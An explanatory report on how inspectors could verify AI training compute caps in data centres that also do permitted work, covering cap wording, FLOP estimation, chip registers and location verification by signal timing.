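# Verifying Training Compute Caps in Facilities That Also Do Permitted Work

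## What a training compute cap is and why shared facilities make it hard to check

A training compute cap is a limit, set by law or agreement, on how much computation may go into making an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A cap can apply to each model, to each facility, or to a share of everything a company computes. Whoever checks compliance must do so in data centres that also serve customers, run experiments and do other work the cap allows.

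Current AI models are very large collections of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running a model to get outputs, as when someone asks a chatbot a question or a developer uses its own model to write code. Training and inference overlap because RL needs a great deal of inference to generate the attempts.

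All of this happens on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so operators connect thousands of them into a cluster, where they exchange data over fast links called the interconnect. The building is called a data centre, and it may hold several clusters.

The arithmetic of a training run is simple. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. Suppose a run achieves 40% of that peak, a share known as utilisation. Then 5,000 chips working for 100 days, which is 12 million chip-hours, deliver

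5,000 chips × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training the leading models, called frontier models, takes far more compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the figure at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). On the assumptions above, a run that size would occupy about 290,000 H100s for the same 100 days.

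### Why limit compute at all

Governments that worry about AI worry about what models can do, and a count of operations is only indirect evidence of that. It is decent evidence, though. The most capable models tend to come out of the largest training runs, and MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements, from March 2026, accordingly treats training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that expects powerful AI to kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions, so it has a strong interest in limits that work.)

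The better argument for capping compute is that inspectors can find it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, compares compute with the other inputs to a large training run. Electricity has too many other uses to be a useful sign of training. Data and algorithms take up so little physical space that inspectors would have to look everywhere for them. AI chips are specialised, and a large run needs thousands of them for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the full report behind MIRI's summary, adds that the supply chain for these chips is narrow enough to monitor.

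For much the same reason, Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, which they define as the amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. A much lower threshold would make inspectors intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Their methods rely on sampling and estimates, so they might not be able to distinguish a small violation from noise. Limiting the scope this way leaves dangerous small-scale work uncovered.

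Training compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Algorithms improve, so a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and chips get faster and more plentiful. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to hold back any fixed level of capability indefinitely this way. They see verification as a means of overseeing the frontier while others prepare defences. They concede that even perfect confirmation that a model took fewer than X FLOP to train could leave no one safer if X was the wrong number or the danger lay elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but allow that later agreements might also have to cover post-training and inference.

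Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. Capability is closer than compute to what people fear, but for now compute is easier to measure. MIRI's judgement in 2026 is that models are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A developer can also estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts, whereas it can measure capability only once there is a model to test.

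### The same chips do the permitted work

Finding 20,000 AI chips in a data centre doesn't show an inspector whether a training compute cap has been broken, because the same chips can be used for permitted work. Under a treaty that bans missiles from a site, by contrast, finding one there is enough to establish a violation.

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI points out, so an operator who says its chips only do inference may be telling the truth but can't prove it by showing the chips. Switching from inference to training is largely a matter of stopping one program and starting another on the same chips in the same building. Engineers who run a service for customers know most of what they would need to keep a training run going, and at a large developer they may do both in the same week. Whether an operator has broken the cap depends on how it has used the chips over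 time, and past computations leave no mark on a chip that an inspector could find.

Some hardware is harder to use for training than for other work. Pretraining across many chips needs very fast links between them, so a cluster with slow links is poorly suited to it. Some companies sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI thinks these would probably be inefficient at pretraining, if they worked at all, but that a determined state might manage it anyway. MIRI would prefer chips designed to make training impossible, but most existing chips were not designed that way.

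A facility's size is also an unreliable guide to whether it is being used for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Developers would normally have good reason to use a few big data centres, but a cap gives those who want to cheat a reason to spread the work across smaller ones.

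An inspector can't simply read everything on the machines, because the information that would show whether the cap held is also what the operator most needs to protect. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the declarations include model weights, training code, training data and records of what users typed. A competitor who took the weights would have the product. In a shared facility, some of the data also belongs to customers who never agreed to an inspection. The inspector therefore has to learn whether the cap held while learning as little else as possible, and much of the technical work in this field aims to allow this.

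### Three questions for the inspector

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party that must show it complies and "verifier" for the party that checks. The prover first reports which large clusters it owns and what it used them for. A facility listed in those reports is a declared facility.

A company might declare a single facility of 20,000 chips and report that, over the last three months, the chips spent 70% of their hours on inference and 30% on small experiments. The verifier would then need answers to three questions.

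1. **Are the declared uses described truly?** The company may have entered a forbidden training run in its books as inference. The verifier tests this by checking the records themselves, for instance by running samples of the declared work again on machines both sides trust and comparing the results.
2. **Do the declared facilities have undeclared uses?** Every entry in the books may be accurate and the books may still be incomplete. Here the verifier turns to compute accounting: work out all the chip-hours that 20,000 chips could have supplied, subtract the hours that the checked workloads explain, and see whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. Power readings, readings from the chips and limits on the links between them all help to narrow the remainder.
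3. **Do undeclared facilities exist?** The company, or its government, may have another cluster that appears in no report. The verifier looks for it by counting chips, preferably from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart think this more reliable than hunting for secret buildings.

The fourth question in Baker and colleagues' framework is whether an honestly declared use complies with the rule. Under a compute cap, answering it mostly means comparing a total with the limit, provided the cap clearly defines what counts toward the total. Staff interviews and whistleblowing can provide evidence on all of these questions.

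The answers depend on each other. The accounting in the second question takes the number of chips as given, so a wrong count makes the accounting wrong. It is also meant to subtract only the hours that true declarations explain, so a false entry that passes the first check makes the remainder look smaller than it is. A verifier can do the three jobs at the same time, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but cannot make up for doing one badly by doing the others well.

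They put this more formally. A rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the chance that the whole regime catches a violation is roughly the smallest of the three:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃).

If the verifier would catch a false record 90% of the time, an undeclared use 80% of the time, and a hidden facility only 20% of the time, a developer who wanted to break the cap could use a hidden facility and be caught only about 20% of the time. Money spent on raising the 90% to 95% would be wasted, because it would not make that developer more likely to be caught. (These percentages are invented; nobody has measured the rates for a working regime.)

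The formula assumes that a cheat uses only one method. A cheat could instead combine all three, mislabelling some hours, omitting others and doing the rest elsewhere, with each piece too small to notice. Where a violation could be split between two checks, Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check to catch anything above half the amount that matters. By the same logic, with three methods each check should catch anything above a third. This makes each check harder, because the verifier has to detect smaller amounts in the same noise.

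### Checking a company and checking a rival state

How good any of these checks has to be depends on who is cheating.

In the company setting, a regulator or auditor checks a firm that is subject to domestic law. The state can inspect the firm's premises, demand documents and prosecute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. MIRI considers some tools designed for treaties overkill for domestic use, because companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law.

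That last claim is an assertion in a footnote and deserves some suspicion. Baker and colleagues cite press reports that leading AI companies have fallen short of their safety commitments and suppressed whistleblowers. Breaking a voluntary promise is a much smaller step than breaking a law with criminal penalties, so the reports don't refute MIRI's claim, but they do suggest that a company with a lot of money at stake will not simply volunteer the truth.

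In the rival-state setting, one government checks another. Scher and Thiergart address this case in their report, asking how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. Here the prover has intelligence services, influence over its chip industry and the power to silence its staff. A chip that reports its location by signing messages with a secret key provides useful evidence when the prover is a company, but MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips and fake the location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier facing such an opponent could classify workloads from power consumption alone, though they think it might work if the verifier could first study samples of the code.

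They also observe that physical access can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet. This helps most when the verifier is checking a company, because the law can compel access. A rival state has to agree to access, and the less it agrees to, the more the verifier must rely on devices, which face their most capable attackers in this setting. A method good enough for a national regulator may therefore be close to useless for a treaty, so anyone who claims that a check works needs to say which setting they mean.

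The two settings can also overlap. Under a treaty, the prover may be a government responsible for private firms on its territory. When one of those firms breaks the cap, the other side will want to know whether the government was behind it. Baker and colleagues would require host governments to report such firms, so that suspicion shifts to the firm if the government reports it and falls on the government if it stays silent.

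### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no binding cap on training compute. It has no single comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), and the White House accord that the leaders of six AI companies signed in September is not legally binding. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

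Such laws do use compute, as a threshold. California's act, for example, applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish and report certain information, but they may continue training. The EU's AI Act works in much the same way, attaching extra duties to models above a certain amount of training compute. The American surveys do not cover Chinese law, so they do not show whether China caps training compute.

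American proposals go further than the laws, but mostly through measures other than a cap on training compute. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises a bill that would prohibit building new AI data centres but would not limit training. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of very serious harm. The dispute over compute reported in early December was about how low to set a threshold for safety duties, and Sacks objected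 that 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers.

The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when the Los Angeles Times reported on it in September (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) interpret the result as something of a mandate to act on AI, but say it is still unclear what form any action would take.

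## Writing a cap that inspectors can measure

The wording of a cap decides what an inspector has to measure, and some wordings call for facts that are very hard to establish. Take a declared facility with 50,000 H100 chips, which serves customers, runs experiments and trains models. Each chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the operator put every chip on a single training run at 40% utilisation, the facility would deliver

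50,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

The facility would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days. A cap could limit the compute that goes into each model, what the facility itself can do, or the share of the company's compute that goes to AI research and development (R&D).

### Per model, per facility or per company

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a per-model limit for a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved the run in writing.

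Under a per-model limit, the inspector has to check the total compute that went into a model, wherever and whenever the developer used it. The limit doesn't restrict inference or the number of models a company trains. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the 50,000-chip facility could finish a model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP about every five days, or nearly 70 a year, and its researchers would learn something from each.

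A facility limit applies to the equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a rule can limit computing speed, in FLOP per second, instead of total computation. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running AI. About 100,000 H100s would reach that limit at peak speed, so the 50,000-chip facility would comply. Scher and colleagues set a far lower limit for unmonitored chips, requiring any connected group with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Inside declared facilities, the treaty's technical body could also restrict the links between chips, the chips' speed or their number formats, so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from forbidden training.

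An inspector can check much of a facility limit on a visit by counting chips and examining how they are connected, without reconstructing months of work. But limiting computing speed only makes a violation take longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working on 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They pair the facility limit with the per-model limit so that unmonitored chips, though still able to break the cap, would do so too slowly to be of much use. A facility limit alone would not stop a developer who is willing to wait or who uses several facilities that each comply.

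Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, favours capping the share of compute used for AI R&D, and gives 10% as an example. He argues that if a rule only delays training runs, software keeps improving in the meantime and progress jumps once the runs go ahead. A cap on the share also covers the experiments that produce the better software.

A cap on AI R&D compute is the hardest of these caps to measure, because the auditor has to know what the computation was for. Suppose a model on the company's chips is writing code. If the code is for a customer, the work is external inference. If it is for the company's own researchers, the work is AI R&D, even though the chips do the same thing in both cases. Lifland points out that a company could also use its publicly deployed models, or another company's models, for R&D and then use the results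 internally. The auditor would need to classify all the compute, then check that none was missing from the total.

A share limit also does not limit the size of a model. Ten per cent of the example facility is 5,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. If the company doubles its chips, it doubles its allowance. The averaging period determines how much of that allowance the company can use at once. With an annual average, it could use the whole year's allowance, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by putting the entire facility on research for 36 days running. A monthly average would allow about the same yearly total, but the company could put the entire facility on research for only three days at a time.

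### The numbers in laws and drafts

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because the current one would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens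 of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the US government, along with their security and risk management practices. The order took effect in October 2023 and was rescinded in January 2025, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). California's act uses the same threshold for its publication and reporting duties.

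People who want an actual ban tend to choose lower numbers. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, made such a ban the main provision of a draft treaty. A review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), lists that draft's limit as 10²¹ FLOP and others as 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms and want a buffer for when algorithms improve. That limit is severe. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, and it is a thousandth of the compute Sacks says a leading model now takes.

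The last column shows how quickly the 50,000-chip facility would reach each line if it did nothing else.

| FLOP | Rule | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti: ban | 51 seconds |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 8 minutes |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of existing models | 84 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: ban on training runs | 14 hours |
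| 10²⁵ | EU: extra duties | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ | US order until January 2025: reporting; California: publication and reporting | 58 days |
| 10²⁷ | *Keep the Future Human*: ban | 1.6 years |

A developer with this facility could break a 10²⁴ limit overnight, so an inspector who came once a week could easily miss it. Breaking a 10²⁶ limit would take two months with the whole facility, or most of a year with a fifth of it. A diversion that large is much harder to keep out of the records. Low limits also bring small sites into scope. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the limit falls, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become intractable.

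### Two ways to estimate a run

An inspector who wants to know how large a declared run was can start from the model or from the chips.

Starting from the model, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are chiefly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, often whole words or parts of words. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

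Starting from the chips, the formula is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

This calculation gave 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day for the example facility. To do it, the inspector needs to know which chips the run used, for how long and how efficiently, but doesn't need access to the model.

The two estimates often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest that developers report both figures, that regulators use the geometric mean, and that a large gap should prompt a closer look. With a spread that wide, an honest developer's two figures could easily differ by a factor of two. If the model formula gives 10²⁵ FLOP and the chip formula gives 2 × 10²⁵, the difference is another six days of computing by the entire facility, enough for a second run of the same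 size. That difference hardly matters for sorting models into broad classes, but under a cap it could conceal a violation, so the inspector needs measured utilisation and detailed logs to narrow the gap.

Some causes of disagreement are predictable. The model formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and entering their full parameter count gives too high an answer. The formula also omits smaller operations that the chips perform. If a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest, Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six.

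The chip formula can give the wrong total if an inspector assumes the wrong number format. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second, so a facility that trains in 8-bit would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. An inspector who assumed 16-bit would record half the true figure. Whoever drafts a cap therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts in full. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, regardless of format. Scher and colleagues would take the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using a smaller format would not lower a developer's count. That seems right, since Erben and colleagues report that precision makes little difference to a model's capabilities when the number of operations is the same.

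The model formula might not hold for more radical methods. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations, and Erben and colleagues calculate from energy use that the 6 in the formula might fall as low as 0.16. A cap that counted only floating-point operations would give developers a reason to switch to such methods.

### What counts as one run

Neither formula shows which computations belong to the run. Developers now build models in several stages, often using other models, so the definition has to specify which computations count toward the total.

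A cap that counts only the weight adjustments in RL, and not the inference that generates the attempts, can miss most of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the training step would have captured about 0.2% of the compute. They would count the self-play too, because the games had little value for training any other model. The gap is usually smaller with language models. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer who generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one uses about 26 FLOP per parameter for each token trained on, compared with 6 under the usual formula.

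If a cap counts the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning (RL), inspectors have to examine the facility's inference. Chips do nearly the same work generating an attempt as answering a customer, so inspectors must find out where the outputs went. Some outputs serve both purposes, since a developer may keep a customer's conversation and train on it later. Counting only the compute used to adjust the model's weights would protect customers' privacy, but a developer could then put most of an RL run's compute into a category that nobody checks.

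Synthetic data, which one model produces for another to learn from, raises a similar problem. In its guidance, the Commission tells developers of the largest models to count the compute used to generate this data, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That exemption is reasonable in a reporting rule but would be a loophole in a cap, because a developer could publish its synthetic data and then train on it without counting the compute that generated it. To enforce the full count, inspectors would need the history of each dataset as well as the records of the chips.

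In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Keep the Future Human* adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, whereas the Commission lets developers leave it out. Suppose the large model took 10²⁷ FLOP and the small one 10²³. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the small model is legal by the Commission's method, but its total is a thousand times the limit if the large model's compute counts. Including that compute reflects the fact that a distilled model can gain abilities that took far more compute to develop than its own training used. But the inspector then has to know the training history of the larger model, which may belong to another company or predate the cap. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably say how much of a helper model's training compute goes into improving the new model's data.

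Whoever writes the cap must decide how to count fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. *Keep the Future Human* adds the new compute to the compute used for the original model. If the original was already over the limit, even an hour of fine-tuning would be a violation. Scher and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. Developers have already released the weights of many large models, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might stop people from making large modifications. Inspectors would have to establish which weights a run started from, because a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be allowed, with approval, for a new model but forbidden for an old one.

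The definition also has to cover repeated training. A developer could fine-tune a model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, then fine-tune the result with the same amount, and continue for ten rounds. Each round would take the example facility about 76 minutes. If each round counts as a separate run, all ten are legal and the limit does little to restrict total training compute. If the rounds are added together, someone has to keep a record of each model's ancestry for as long as anyone keeps training it.

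Because a cap has to withstand attempts to evade it, it seems better to count every run that updates weights, including failed ones. This is harsher on developers whose runs crash, but it is far easier to check, because the inspector only needs to know what the chips did. To exclude failed runs, the inspector would have to confirm that the developer really abandoned the weights, and a copy is easy to keep. Scher and colleagues lean towards counting every run, and include large-scale searches for good training settings in their definition of a training run. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments, arguing that they contribute to general knowledge and not to the final model's parameters, and the Commission takes a similar view.

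Finally, a developer can divide one run among several sites or cloud providers. If ten providers each contribute a tenth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, each sees only 10²⁴ FLOP, and a rule applied to each provider separately would miss the violation. Rahman and Tajdari call this compute structuring. They cite Seferis and Fist's argument that it is detectable, but note that detection depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own chips.

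The sites may not even need to exchange data during training. A developer can train several copies of a model separately, on different data, and merge their weights afterwards. Erben and colleagues would count the shared starting model once and then add the compute spent on each copy. The rule is sensible, but no single site has the records to apply it. An authority would have to collect reports from all the providers and match the parts of each run. Its total would omit compute from any provider it didn't know about.

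## Counting the chips and finding undeclared ones

Inspectors can account for hours only on chips they know about. If a company declares 50,000 chips and owns 53,000, every hour on the declared chips can be accounted for while the other 3,000 train a forbidden model. The inventory therefore has to come first, and the cap determines how accurate it must be.

### How many missing chips would matter

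Take a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per model and a cheat who is willing to let a secret run last 100 days. Rearranging the chip formula gives

chips = cap ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time) = 10²⁵ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,900.

About 2,900 missing H100s would be enough to reach a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A cheat who could wait a year would need only about 800. Training in 8-bit would roughly halve either number. The number of chips scales with the cap, so a 100-day run would need 290 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 29,000 at 10²⁶.

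In a country with a million AI chips, 2,900 is 0.3% of the total. Even a register that was 99.5% complete would miss 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. A cheater would have to bring the chips together and link them, so 2,900 chips that went missing one at a time across a hundred companies are less worrying than 2,900 from a single shipment.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

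A chip register is a database of individual chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests it might hold each chip's unique identifier, its buyer and its site or country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, set up a central register. BIS currently has export filings, which add up shipments over time but don't show which chips are in a building now. Certain pre-approved foreign data centres must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

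A register built for a compute cap would need to follow each chip through its whole life, with entries roughly like these.

| Event | What to record | What the entry guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, chip type, factory, date | Chips that never enter the register |
| Sale and shipping | Seller, buyer, carrier, the server that holds the chip | Loss or diversion on the way |
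| Installation | Owner, site, rack, date | Delivery to a different building |
| Resale or move | Old and new owner or site, with both confirming | Sales to companies that exist only on paper |
| Repair | Who has the chip, when it is due back, the replacement's number | Swapping a working chip for a dead one |
| Scrapping | Serial number, witness, what became of the remains | Chips that owners destroy only on paper |

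The sales chain makes chips hard to track. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors, who sell to a large, scattered network of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald don't think anyone could follow every chip through that network, so they would trace a random sample through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents. American law doesn't hold a manufacturer responsible for what resellers do unless the manufacturer knows that a reseller plans to divert the chips. A register would probably work better if each owner stayed responsible for a chip until the next owner confirmed receiving it.

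Owners could hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of hardware failures. At that rate, a country with a million chips would replace 4,500 a year, which is more than the 2,900 that matter. If its owners reported a rate of 0.75%, they would keep 3,000 working chips a year that the register listed as scrapped, and an outsider would struggle to call that rate implausible. Inspectors therefore need to see the chips reported as failed, or at least a random sample.

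Production figures give the register an upper limit that doesn't depend on what owners report. Factories make chips on silicon wafers, and a standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. A factory that processed 20,000 wafers in a year can't have made more than 1.2 million chips. But some chips on every wafer are defective, and manufacturers keep the percentage that work a trade secret. If an inspector knows only that it lies between 75% and 80%, the uncertainty is 60,000 chips, about twenty times the number that matters under a 10²⁵ cap. Wafer counts could therefore expose a factory that hid a large part of its output, but they are much too imprecise to reveal one missing cluster. To detect that, inspectors would have to count finished chips as they leave the plant in every country that makes AI chips, including China, whose domestic chips would never appear in an American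 export register.

### Checking a hall against the register

Inspectors who visit a data centre need to sample from both the register and the racks. Picking serial numbers at random from the register and asking to see those chips can reveal that chips are missing. Picking racks at random and checking their chips against the register can reveal chips that nobody registered.

The samples can be small. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is about (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose 2,900 of a facility's 50,000 chips are missing, so f is 5.8%. A sample of about 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If 2,900 were missing from a million chips across many facilities, inspectors would need to check about 1,030 in total for the same chance.

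This arithmetic works only if inspectors can tell when a chip is missing. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as summarised by Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme included filling a facility with non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone present, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment runs. A chip can provide stronger proof by identifying itself while switched on, using a secret key stored inside it.

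A company with two halls could also show inspectors the same chips twice if the visits were a week apart. Visiting both on the same day would prevent this. Where inspectors can't easily visit, Avellar and Grunewald suggest video tours, in which an auditor gives staff unpredictable instructions so that the feed is harder to fake. Another option is to order the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country. This check works less well for a compute cap, because the owner could fetch a chip from a secret site in the next city within two days.

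### Measuring location from a distance

Between visits, the verifier wants to confirm that chips are still at their registered locations. Satellite navigation is poorly suited to this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that its signals often can't get through data centre walls, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. Most proposals instead rely on measuring how quickly a chip can answer a message.

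1. The verifier sets up "landmark" servers in known places.
2. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new, a recorded answer won't work.
4. The landmark stops the timer and works out the greatest distance the message could have covered.
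5. Other landmarks do the same. Each result puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka and a chip that should be in Tokyo. Network measurements between the two cities give a round trip of 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If someone has moved the chip to Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48.5 milliseconds and the limit becomes 4,848 km. That range includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, but the owner can no longer show that it hasn't.

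The evidence is one-sided because anyone can delay a reply, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. Ordinary network traffic is also slow and indirect. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an anonymous design document that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, suggests taking about 20 measurements in a row, using the fastest, and repeating the test over hours or days before flagging a chip.

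Estimates of accuracy vary widely. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests of rented chips against public landmarks around the world. The method placed a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, within 44 km of its claimed data centre, and an older V100, which had fewer landmarks nearby, within 270 km. In each case it rejected all 11 false locations tested. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the research centre CSET estimates an accuracy of about 20 miles at best.

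That is good enough for export controls, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. It is much less helpful for a compute cap, because a circle with a radius of 44 km can contain a whole city, including both the declared facility and a secret one. A landmark in the declared hall would work better. If chips there had to respond within 0.1 milliseconds, they couldn't be more than 10 km away, though another building could also be within that distance.

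Determined opponents have several ways to interfere:

- **Adding delay.** IAPS cites experiments in which attackers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection.
- **Using faster private cables.** These make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it would over the ordinary internet. IAPS estimates that a line of about 100 km would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is trivial next to the price of a cluster. The verifier can calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which no cable can beat, but then perhaps more than half of honest chips would fail the test.
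- **Taking over landmarks.** In one study that IAPS describes, control of a third of the landmarks moved the result by about 700 km.
- **Extracting the secret key.** With the key, a decoy can answer at the declared site while the real chip works elsewhere.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to solve the last problem by identifying chips through tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. They ran a test program on 24 H200 chips and matched the results to the right chip 98.8% of the time, or 100% when they used the better of two runs. The sample is very small, and they haven't yet shown that the fingerprints survive changes in temperature or years of use. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who finished it 0.34% faster would gain 10 milliseconds, enough to hide 1,000 km of distance.

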